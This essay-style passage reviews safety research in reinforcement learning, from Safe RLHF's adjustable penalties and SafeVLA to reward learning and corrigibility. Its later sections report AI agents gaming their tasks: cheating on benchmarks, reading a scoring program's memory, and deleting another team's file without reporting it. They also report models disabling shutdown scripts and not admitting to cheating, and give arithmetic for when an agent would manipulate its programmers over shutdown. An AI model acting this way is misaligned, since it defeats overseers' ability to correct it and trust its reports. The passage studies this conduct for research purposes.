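The language model trains on R − λC, where the multiplier λ sets the current penalty for harm. Suppose the thorough answer to the serial killer question has a reward of 6 and a cost of 4, and the refusal has a reward of 1 and a cost of −3. With λ = 0.5, the thorough answer scores 4 and the refusal 2.5, so the model learns to answer. With λ = 1, the scores are 2 and 4, and it learns to refuse. The program keeps updating the multiplier:

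ln λ_new = ln λ_old + α × λ_old × (E[C] + d).

If λ is 1 and the learning rate α is 0.01, λ rises by about 5% when the average cost is 5 above the limit and falls by about 5% when the average cost is 5 below it.

Safety Gym's Lagrangian methods used the same kind of adjustable penalty as Safe RLHF. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) cites Ray and colleagues for this penalty when describing Safe RLHF. Dai and colleagues cite Altman's book on constrained MDPs and a 2017 paper by Chow and colleagues, but none of the helicopter competition papers. Safe RLHF therefore shares a formalism with some of the early work on safe exploration, but there is no evidence that it descends from the competition.

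Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a small language model from 2023. From the second round of training on, they also attacked the model with hostile questions and added the successful ones to its training. In an evaluation that included many questions designed to provoke harmful answers, the share of answers that people judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In direct comparisons, human ratings rose by 364 Elo points (the scale used in chess) for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, equivalent to beating the original model about 89% and 80% of the time.

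The added questions may explain part of the improvement, so a comparison within the first round is better evidence for the adjustable penalty. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed values of λ between 0.01 and 100. The extreme values improved one quality but worsened the other, and even the best middle values did worse than the adjustable penalty. *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, a 2025 paper, nevertheless returns to a fixed penalty.

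Safe RLHF covered only single question-and-answer exchanges. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) extends it to continuing conversations and proves that its algorithms converge. The method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) balances reward against cost while the language model generates text, without changing the model.

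Safe RLHF also allows the model to exceed the limit during training, when people must read its harmful answers to rate them. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) addresses this problem with a method that collects feedback on slightly altered copies of the model. With high probability, all of these copies meet the safety limits.

### One dangerous answer in 20,000

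A limit on average cost can permit rare but severe harm. Suppose an assistant has to keep its average cost at or below −3. Out of 20,000 answers, 19,999 are harmless and cost −4 each, while one gives a working recipe for a poison and costs 15. The average is

(19,999 × (−4) + 15) / 20,000 = −3.999.

The assistant easily meets the limit. If it answers a million questions a day, it gives out the recipe about 50 times a day.

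The recipe would need a cost of nearly 20,000 to push the average over the limit. A cost model that learns from comparisons is unlikely to produce such a number, because a cost difference of 5 already predicts that more than 99% of people will judge the higher-cost answer more harmful. Once everyone agrees that a poison recipe is worse than an insult, further comparisons cannot show how much worse it is. In the helicopter contest, by contrast, a single early crash could outweigh thousands of good flights.

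Peng and colleagues call this problem "safety compensation", because the low costs of safe answers offset the high costs of harmful ones. In their simplest example, a safe answer has a cost of −10 and a harmful one has a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of 0 even though half the answers are harmful.

They also showed that this happens in practice. They started with a language model that already met the average limit even though nearly half of its answers were harmful, and training it further under the same limit did not make it safer.

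### Stricter limits

As a remedy, Peng and colleagues replace C with max(C, 0). A safe answer then adds nothing to the average, however low its cost, so it can't offset a harmful one. Requiring this new average to be zero is equivalent to the strict goal that Dai and colleagues had given up. In experiments on Alpaca-7B and Llama 3.2-3B, this method made the models safer than limiting the average of C did.

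Rare harmful answers are still hard to remove by training. The poison recipe adds only 15 / 20,000 = 0.00075 to the new average. If the program trains on batches of 500 answers, about one batch in 40 contains the recipe. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that finding a model that never gives a harmful answer is "notoriously challenging (if not impossible)".

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, deal with a different uncertainty, which is that a model's average cost in a sample may be lower than its true average. They set aside some questions for a safety test after training. From the model's answers to these questions, they calculate an upper bound on its average cost:

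upper bound = sample mean + t × s / √m.

Here m is the number of answers, s is the standard deviation of their costs, and t depends on the desired confidence. If the bound exceeds the limit, the program returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. During training, the program adds a similar safety margin to the cost, so the model is more likely to pass.

In 30 trials at a confidence level of 90%, the program never returned a model that broke the limit. A program that failed 10% of the time would have only a 4% chance of getting through 30 trials without a failure, so the trials are barely enough to support the promised level. But every model passed the safety test, so the trials did not show whether the test catches bad ones. In a separate experiment with five limits and only one run per method at each limit, the new method met all five and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

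The guarantee still covers only the average. In a test with 4,000 questions, as in that experiment, the assistant with the poison recipe has an 82% chance of never giving it out. Even if it gives out the recipe once, the upper bound is about −3.99, well below the limit of −3.

The guarantee also depends on the cost model, which is used both to train the language model and to evaluate it. Chittepu and colleagues trained this cost model on rankings alone, without the labels that fixed the zero point in Safe RLHF, so it is unclear how much harm a cost of zero represents. They also assume that users will ask the same kinds of questions as in the test, but acknowledge that people may reword harmful requests to evade detection.

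### Looking at the worst answers

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) takes another approach, comparing the whole distribution of a new model's costs with the original model's. If each model's answers are sorted from least to most harmful, the new model's answer should have a lower cost than the original's at every rank, including the median and the worst. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance.

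Users can give some levels more weight than others. If all the weight is on the worst 1% of answers, for example, the method uses their average cost, known as conditional value at risk. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues report that their models were less harmful than models trained with Safe RLHF, and about as helpful. The improvement carried over to HarmBench, a set of test requests unlike those in training.

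To catch a rare harm, however, the user has to look at a very small share of the answers. In the poison example, a limit of −3 gives these results:

| Answers included | Average cost | Meets the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| All 20,000 | −3.999 | Yes |
| Worst 1% (200) | −3.905 | Yes |
| Worst 0.1% (20) | −3.05 | Yes |
| Worst 0.01% (2) | 5.5 | No |

Only the last of these limits detects the recipe, and the program would need tens of thousands of answers to estimate the average reliably.

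The condition that the program uses in training is also weaker than dominance. If Q(q) is the cost at level q of the sorted answers, where q runs from 0 for the least harmful to 1 for the most harmful, the condition is

∫₀¹ max(0, Q_original(q) − Q_new(q)) dq ≥ κ.

The integral adds up the improvements and ignores any level at which the new model is worse. Unless the worst answers get extra weight, a new model could therefore meet the condition by making most answers slightly safer and a few much more dangerous. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that this measure alone does not prove dominance.

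### Robots that follow instructions

A vision-language-action model receives camera images and an instruction, such as "find a bed", and controls a robot's movements. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained such models with separate safety costs. Jiaming Ji and Josef Dai worked on both SafeVLA and Safe RLHF, an earlier project on language models, and Ji had also led the work on the safety benchmark Safety-Gymnasium.

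Zhang and colleagues built simulated homes with five kinds of danger:

- narrow corners where the robot can get stuck or collide repeatedly;
- obstacles that the robot has seen but that are no longer in view;
- fragile objects close together;
- precariously placed objects, such as a knife on the edge of a table;
- dangerous equipment, such as a hot stove.

Each violation adds 1 to the cost. The program maximises task success while keeping the average total cost under a limit, again with adjustable multipliers. Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 20% of the cost reached by FLaRe, an earlier method that trains only for success. The limit therefore depends on how many violations occurred under FLaRe rather than on how much damage a household would accept.

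The table gives the success rate, followed by the average cost per attempt.

| Task | FLaRe | FLaRe with a fixed penalty | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2%; 12.4 | 75.0%; 4.8 | 86.5%; 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2%; 7.1 | 91.8%; 7.5 | 92.8%; 0.4 |
| Find and pick up an object | 60.5%; 43.4 | 45.0%; 18.2 | 63.7%; 8.1 |

SafeVLA reduced the average cost by 83.58% compared with FLaRe and succeeded slightly more often. When Zhang and colleagues gave the robots tasks they could hardly ever complete, FLaRe's average cost was 71.7 and SafeVLA's was 2.2. SafeVLA's robot often searched cautiously for a while and then stopped, whereas FLaRe's kept colliding with things.

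SafeVLA's safety depended heavily on its training environment. When Zhang and colleagues trained it in simple one-room scenes without the five dangers, its safety cost for finding an object rose from 1.9 to 5.0, slightly worse than that of FLaRe with a fixed penalty.

Zhang and colleagues also report that SafeVLA eliminated attempts with a total cost above 10. This claim probably applies only to an easier task, since it is hard to reconcile with the average cost of 8.1 on the hardest one. Altering the colours in a test raised that average to 15.3. They also tried a trained policy on a real two-armed robot, and it avoided obstacles much as it had in simulation.

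Later work criticises SafeVLA for relying on penalties during training. *VLSA* (2025) argues that such training cannot enforce a boundary once the robot is running, and proposes a separate layer that does so without retraining the model. *ShieldVLA* (2026) objects that limits on expected cost often leave some violations or make the robot too cautious. Its method uses camera images to estimate where the robot can still stay safe. The robot trains for reward within that region and trains to recover near the edge. The method reduced safety costs by 57% on average and raised the success rate by 0.13 compared with SafeVLA.

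The boundary resembles the one Hans and colleagues drew for their gas turbine, but *ShieldVLA* bases its own on reachability analysis, a method from control theory.

*SafeDojo* (2026) uses a video model to predict the safety costs of a robot's actions, so that training can take harm into account before it happens.

### Violations as their own rate

People who evaluate a finished model don't have to choose a penalty or a limit, because they can report how often the model breaks a rule. The security company Gray Swan does this in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, which publishes the results of 17 benchmarks separately. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to complete a task. A model's result on this benchmark is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

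Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program, defeating the purpose of a task and crossing a forbidden boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it.

Across 20 models, the cheating rate ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models from the same company also differed widely. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

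A violation rate avoids the problem of safety compensation because good behaviour in one run cannot cancel a violation in another. But it counts a minor violation the same as a disastrous one, and averaging over scenarios can hide where the violations happen. A model that cheated in 20% of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also score 0.8%.

Very rare violations remain hard to detect. To show with 95% confidence that a model breaks a rule less than once in 20,000 runs, evaluators would need about 60,000 runs without a violation.

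They also can't rely on the model to report what it did. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of cheating in cybersecurity tasks, with 475 runs per model. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. When AISI asked the models about their behaviour afterwards, they did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

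## What the benchmarks assumed and so could not test

Cheating of this kind was impossible in the helicopter competition, because an agent could only send four numbers to a simulator, and a separate program kept the score. The organisers also assumed that their reward formula described good flying, that their four crash limits covered every danger, and that nothing but the helicopter could be harmed. Researchers who dropped one of these assumptions ended up working on different problems, several of which are now central to AI alignment.

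### Who decides what good flying is

The organisers used the same formula to reward agents and to rank them, so the agent with the best score was by definition the best pilot. The formula had no term for how the agent moved the controls, so an agent could jerk all four from one extreme to the other ten times a second and lose points only for the resulting wobble.

The first controllers that Abbeel and colleagues tried on their real helicopter in 2006 had a similar fault. They switched rapidly between low and high values and flew badly, so the team added a penalty for changing the controls from one step to the next. This worked for funnels, in which the helicopter flies sideways in a circle with its nose or tail towards the centre. But flips and rolls need fast control changes, so the team first calculated the ideal control movements for a flight without disturbances, then penalised only departures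 from that plan.

The final reward had 24 terms, including squared errors, squared control inputs and squared changes in those inputs, and each term needed a weight. To find the weights, the team recorded a pilot's flight and used a method that two of its members had already published.

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) starts from the observation that people can often do a task without being able to write down its reward. A driver weighs speed against following distance, pedestrians, the kerb and a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could drive, but they did not believe they could state those weights with confidence. They wrote that, in practice, engineers adjust a reward by hand until the machine behaves as intended.

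Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour. Ng and Russell set out the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. One difficulty is that many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, since it makes every policy equally good.

Abbeel and Ng got around this by aiming for the expert's performance instead of the expert's true reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w · φ(s). The expected return of a policy is then w · μ, where μ lists the expected discounted total of each feature. The algorithm runs as follows:

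1. It starts with an arbitrary policy.
2. It looks for weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by as wide a margin as possible.
3. If even the widest margin is tiny, it stops.
4. Otherwise it trains a new policy for those weights and goes back to step 2.

Suppose a cyclist's rides take 30 minutes and cross two busy junctions on average. An agent whose rides have the same averages does as well as the cyclist whether the cyclist minds a busy junction as much as one or ten extra minutes, so nobody has to find out which.

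For 24 features, the paper's formula requires about 33,000 demonstrations to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the learned policy's return falls short of the expert's by at most a tenth of the largest possible return. A more immediate problem on the helicopter was that the weights the algorithm proposed along the way were "often unsafe to fly". Step 2 picks weights that distinguish the expert from earlier policies, and a policy trained on those weights may fly badly. Learning a reward can therefore involve dangerous exploration too.

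The team kept the idea and chose the weights by hand, taking about an hour to find some that let the helicopter flip indefinitely in simulation. The real helicopter oscillated during its own flips but not during the pilot's, so the team raised the penalty for control changes.

By 2010 Abbeel and colleagues were using the pilot to define the flight path as well. They recorded about ten attempts at a manoeuvre, kept roughly the best five and inferred the path the pilot had been trying to fly. They could not simply average the attempts, because the attempts ran at different speeds and the average might be physically impossible. The reward penalised deviation from the inferred path, and a fairly wide range of such rewards worked well.

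García and Fernández credit the competition's helicopter software to Abbeel, Coates, Ng and a fourth researcher, Hunter. So some of the people who knew best how hard it was to write a reward for a helicopter supplied the simulator for a contest with a fixed, unweighted formula. A contest has to score every entrant by the same formula, so it can't test whether that formula is any good.

Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* stresses how similar its author's alignment proposal is to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. In the proposal, an expert called Hugh demonstrates the task, Eva learns to distinguish Hugh's behaviour from the machine's, and Arthur searches for behaviour that Eva will take for Hugh's.

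Learning from demonstrations still requires somebody who can do the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) cites Ng and Russell for that approach, but instead has people say only which of two short clips looks better. With about 900 of these comparisons, the researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. The training of chatbots from human feedback grew out of this method.

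### Dangers that nobody listed

Learning the reward from a pilot still requires someone to list the dangers, because someone has to choose the features. If the expert cares about something the features omit, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee weakens in proportion to what is missing. A driving agent with no feature for pedestrians could match the expert on every feature and still run people over.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes the problem of side effects. A robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its way. The designers can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but they would also have to think of the walls, the sockets and much else in the room.

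A general penalty for changing the environment would remove the need for the list. The simplest version measures how far the present state is from the starting state, but an agent trained on it would also try to stop changes caused by nature or other people. A better version compares the present state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. But doing nothing can be drastic when, for example, a robot is carrying a heavy box. A helicopter is a clearer example, because it soon crashes if the agent lets go of the controls. Amodei and colleagues suggest comparing the agent with a safe but mediocre policy instead, and the competition's baseline policy would have suited that role.

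"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also considers limiting the agent's influence, which could be measured by empowerment, the amount of information that an agent's actions can convey to its future surroundings. But a button that cuts off power to a million homes counts for only one bit, and an agent penalised for empowerment might smash a vase to remove the option of smashing it later. These proposals are sketches, and their flaws show why designers keep falling back on lists.

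### Harm to bystanders

García and Fernández count a state as an error state if reaching it stops the episode and harms the agent, the system that is learning or anything outside them. Harm to outsiders could never occur in the competition's helicopter task because the simulator contained only the helicopter and the wind.

The real XCell Tempest is a helicopter weighing about six kilograms. If it passed 15 metres from its target at 4 metres per second in the simulator, the agent would lose 241 points for that decision. The penalty would be the same if a crowd were standing there. A helicopter can therefore have a perfect safety record in the contest while flying in a way that would injure people.

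Amodei and colleagues describe side effects as a stand-in for negative externalities, or harms to others. On this view, an agent needs some model of other people's interests, because a change that everyone likes is not a problem. Tests of software agents now include third parties, as in Gray Swan's storage task, where the agent deleted another team's file.

### When the agent can reach the score

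In the mathematics of reinforcement learning, the reward comes from the environment. But Amodei and colleagues point out that a real machine has to compute the reward somewhere, perhaps in a sensor or a set of transistors, and an agent with enough freedom of action could tamper with that computation. They call the broader problem reward hacking. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess could close its eyes, and one rewarded for cleaning up messes could make more of them.

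The problem was already known when the competition began. In 2002 Bird and Layzell used artificial evolution, the technique the Amsterdam team later used for its helicopter policies, to design an electronic oscillator. One evolved circuit produced its signal by picking up radio waves from nearby computers, using the tracks on its circuit board as an antenna. Both *Concrete Problems* and the main early paper on shutting down AI systems cite this example.

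A helicopter agent could exploit the scoring rules, for example by saving risky experiments for the last seconds of a flight, but none of its four controls affected the program that applied those rules. Coding agents work on the same kind of computer as the programs that test them, and can sometimes access those programs. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the research organisation METR, describes a model that was told to write a faster program. The model's code searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer and returned that. In one set of research tasks, OpenAI's o3 model did something similar in about 30% of its runs.

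The defences in *Concrete Problems* include isolating the agent from its reward signal, capping the reward, and planting deliberate weaknesses as trip wires that alert people when the agent exploits them. A capable agent might recognise a trip wire and cheat somewhere else. A cap would not stop the cleaning robot from closing its eyes, since doing so already earns the ordinary maximum reward.

### A payoff for being switched off

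An agent that can influence its score may also be able to influence the people who could stop it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. Such an agent tolerates being altered or switched off and does not deceive its programmers. It also repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them, and builds only corrigible agents.

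In the helicopter contest, a program ended each flight and the agent could not resist. Soares and colleagues consider an agent that can resist being shut down. If its programmers press a shutdown button, it receives a fixed payoff for shutting down. Otherwise it keeps earning points for its work.

Suppose an agent expects 10 points from its work, and its programmers are 50% likely to press the button. The agent can trick them into leaving the button alone, which lowers the chance to 10%, or provoke them into pressing it, which raises the chance to 90%. Doing either distracts the agent and reduces the value of its work to 9 points.

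| Payoff for shutting down | Leave the programmers alone | Prevent shutdown | Provoke shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The agent resists shutdown if the payoff is below 7.75 and seeks it if the payoff is above 10.25. If manipulation carries no penalty, only a payoff of exactly 10 removes both incentives. An agent that wants to be switched off might do something terrible to make people press the button.

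Setting the crash penalty was a similar problem but much easier to solve. The organisers only had to make crashing worse than flying on, so any large enough penalty would work, whereas a payoff for shutdown can be too high or too low. Nothing suggests that Soares and colleagues took the idea from the helicopter task.

They also reject the competition's approach of adding penalties for bad behaviour. An agent that has a reason to deceive its programmers but is penalised for deception would look for ways to mislead them that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover. They compare adding such a penalty to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread. A penalty was good enough for the helicopter because an agent with four controls had few ways to avoid it.

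In a simple model of an agent with a shutdown button, setting the reward for shutting down equal to the most the agent could get by continuing its task makes it indifferent to whether the button is pressed. But an indifferent agent also has no reason to keep the button working. Thornley (2024) still considers shutdown an unsolved problem, and more one of engineering than of philosophy.

Some evidence now comes from real models. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, gave models simple problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models disabled the shutdown script, in up to 97% of runs in one set-up, and some did so even when told to allow the shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, examined the same test that year and found that the resistance disappeared once the prompt made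 clear that shutdown took priority over the task. Confusion about the instructions may explain much of the behaviour, but for someone trying to stop a machine, whether the script runs matters more than why the model disabled it.

### Safety of the whole system

Engineers who study accidents make a more basic objection, that safety is a property of the whole system rather than of an agent. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson argues that safety emerges from how a system's parts interact, including its operators and managers. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. The likely cause was that the software mistook a brief signal from the unfolding legs for touchdown and shut off the engines too early, although the legs and the software both worked as specified.

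Roel Dobbe applies Nancy Leveson's ideas to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He argues that designers have to analyse hazards across the whole system, including where people use it, whom it affects and which institutions oversee it, because design choices in a model or algorithm cannot make an AI system safe on their own.

Abbeel and colleagues at Stanford found in simulation that their helicopter controllers were affected most by noise in the estimates of the helicopter's state, together with the delay from a filter that smoothed the sensor readings. The real helicopter's satellite receiver was accurate to about two centimetres, but only while its antenna pointed at the sky, so the team eventually used cameras on the ground to track flips and rolls. The competition gave its agents exact measurements with no delay, which removed the biggest difficulty the team had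 found, one that came from outside the learning algorithm.

Safety research is also much broader than any one of these benchmarks. In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh review the published research and find much practical work on existing systems, such as making them harder to fool and easier to interpret. They object to equating AI safety with preventing human extinction and treat the field as an extension of older safety engineering. Their sources include studies of aviation and hospital care.

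### How a benchmark can narrow a field

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue that researchers treat a few convenient collections of images or language puzzles as measures of general ability, which no finite collection can measure. The title refers to a children's story about a museum that claims to contain everything.

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) found in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* that researchers working on a given task concentrated on fewer and fewer datasets between 2015 and 2020. A few elite institutions had produced many of the most used datasets.

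A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. For *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Many of the benchmarks claimed to measure abstract qualities such as reasoning or safety without defining them clearly, and only about 16% included statistical tests for comparing models.

Guss, Milani and colleagues (2021), who organised a later contest, write with pride in *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* that such competitions have "formed the basis for standard research benchmarks". The helicopter contest had little such influence on safety. Safety Gym is a better example of narrowing, since researchers in 2026 were still using its limit of 25 unsafe steps.

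### In the organisers' defence

The organisers never offered their score as a measure of safety, so anyone who took a good score as proof of a safe helicopter was using it for a purpose they had not intended. The 2008 contest was announced on the blog hunch.net as a way to compare learning methods directly, and Whiteson and colleagues wanted to reward agents that learned during the test over agents with hard-coded solutions. The organisers are harder to defend on realism, because the same announcement promised "important and realistic domains" and named helicopter control as a problem of real-world complexity.

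It would also be unfair to expect the organisers to have anticipated a field that hardly existed. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, counted publications and found a marked increase only from 2015. Still, some warnings were available. In 2004 Abbeel and Ng wrote about the difficulty of choosing rewards, and in 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid being shut down.

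The best argument for the narrow task is that people could count failures on it. Nobody disputed that the Amsterdam agent had crashed in 2009, so the team could look for the cause and test a remedy. Researchers cannot yet do this for side effects in general, because they have not agreed on what to count. Whiteson and colleagues also argued that if general methods are too hard to develop directly, researchers can begin with a very specific task and gradually broaden it.

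Organisers could have broadened the helicopter task considerably by adding noisy sensors, bystanders and a penalty for violent control movements. But if an agent could alter its own score, the contest would rank agents partly by how well they tampered. To detect tampering, evaluators need a second measure that the agent cannot access, like the hidden score in DeepMind's gridworlds.
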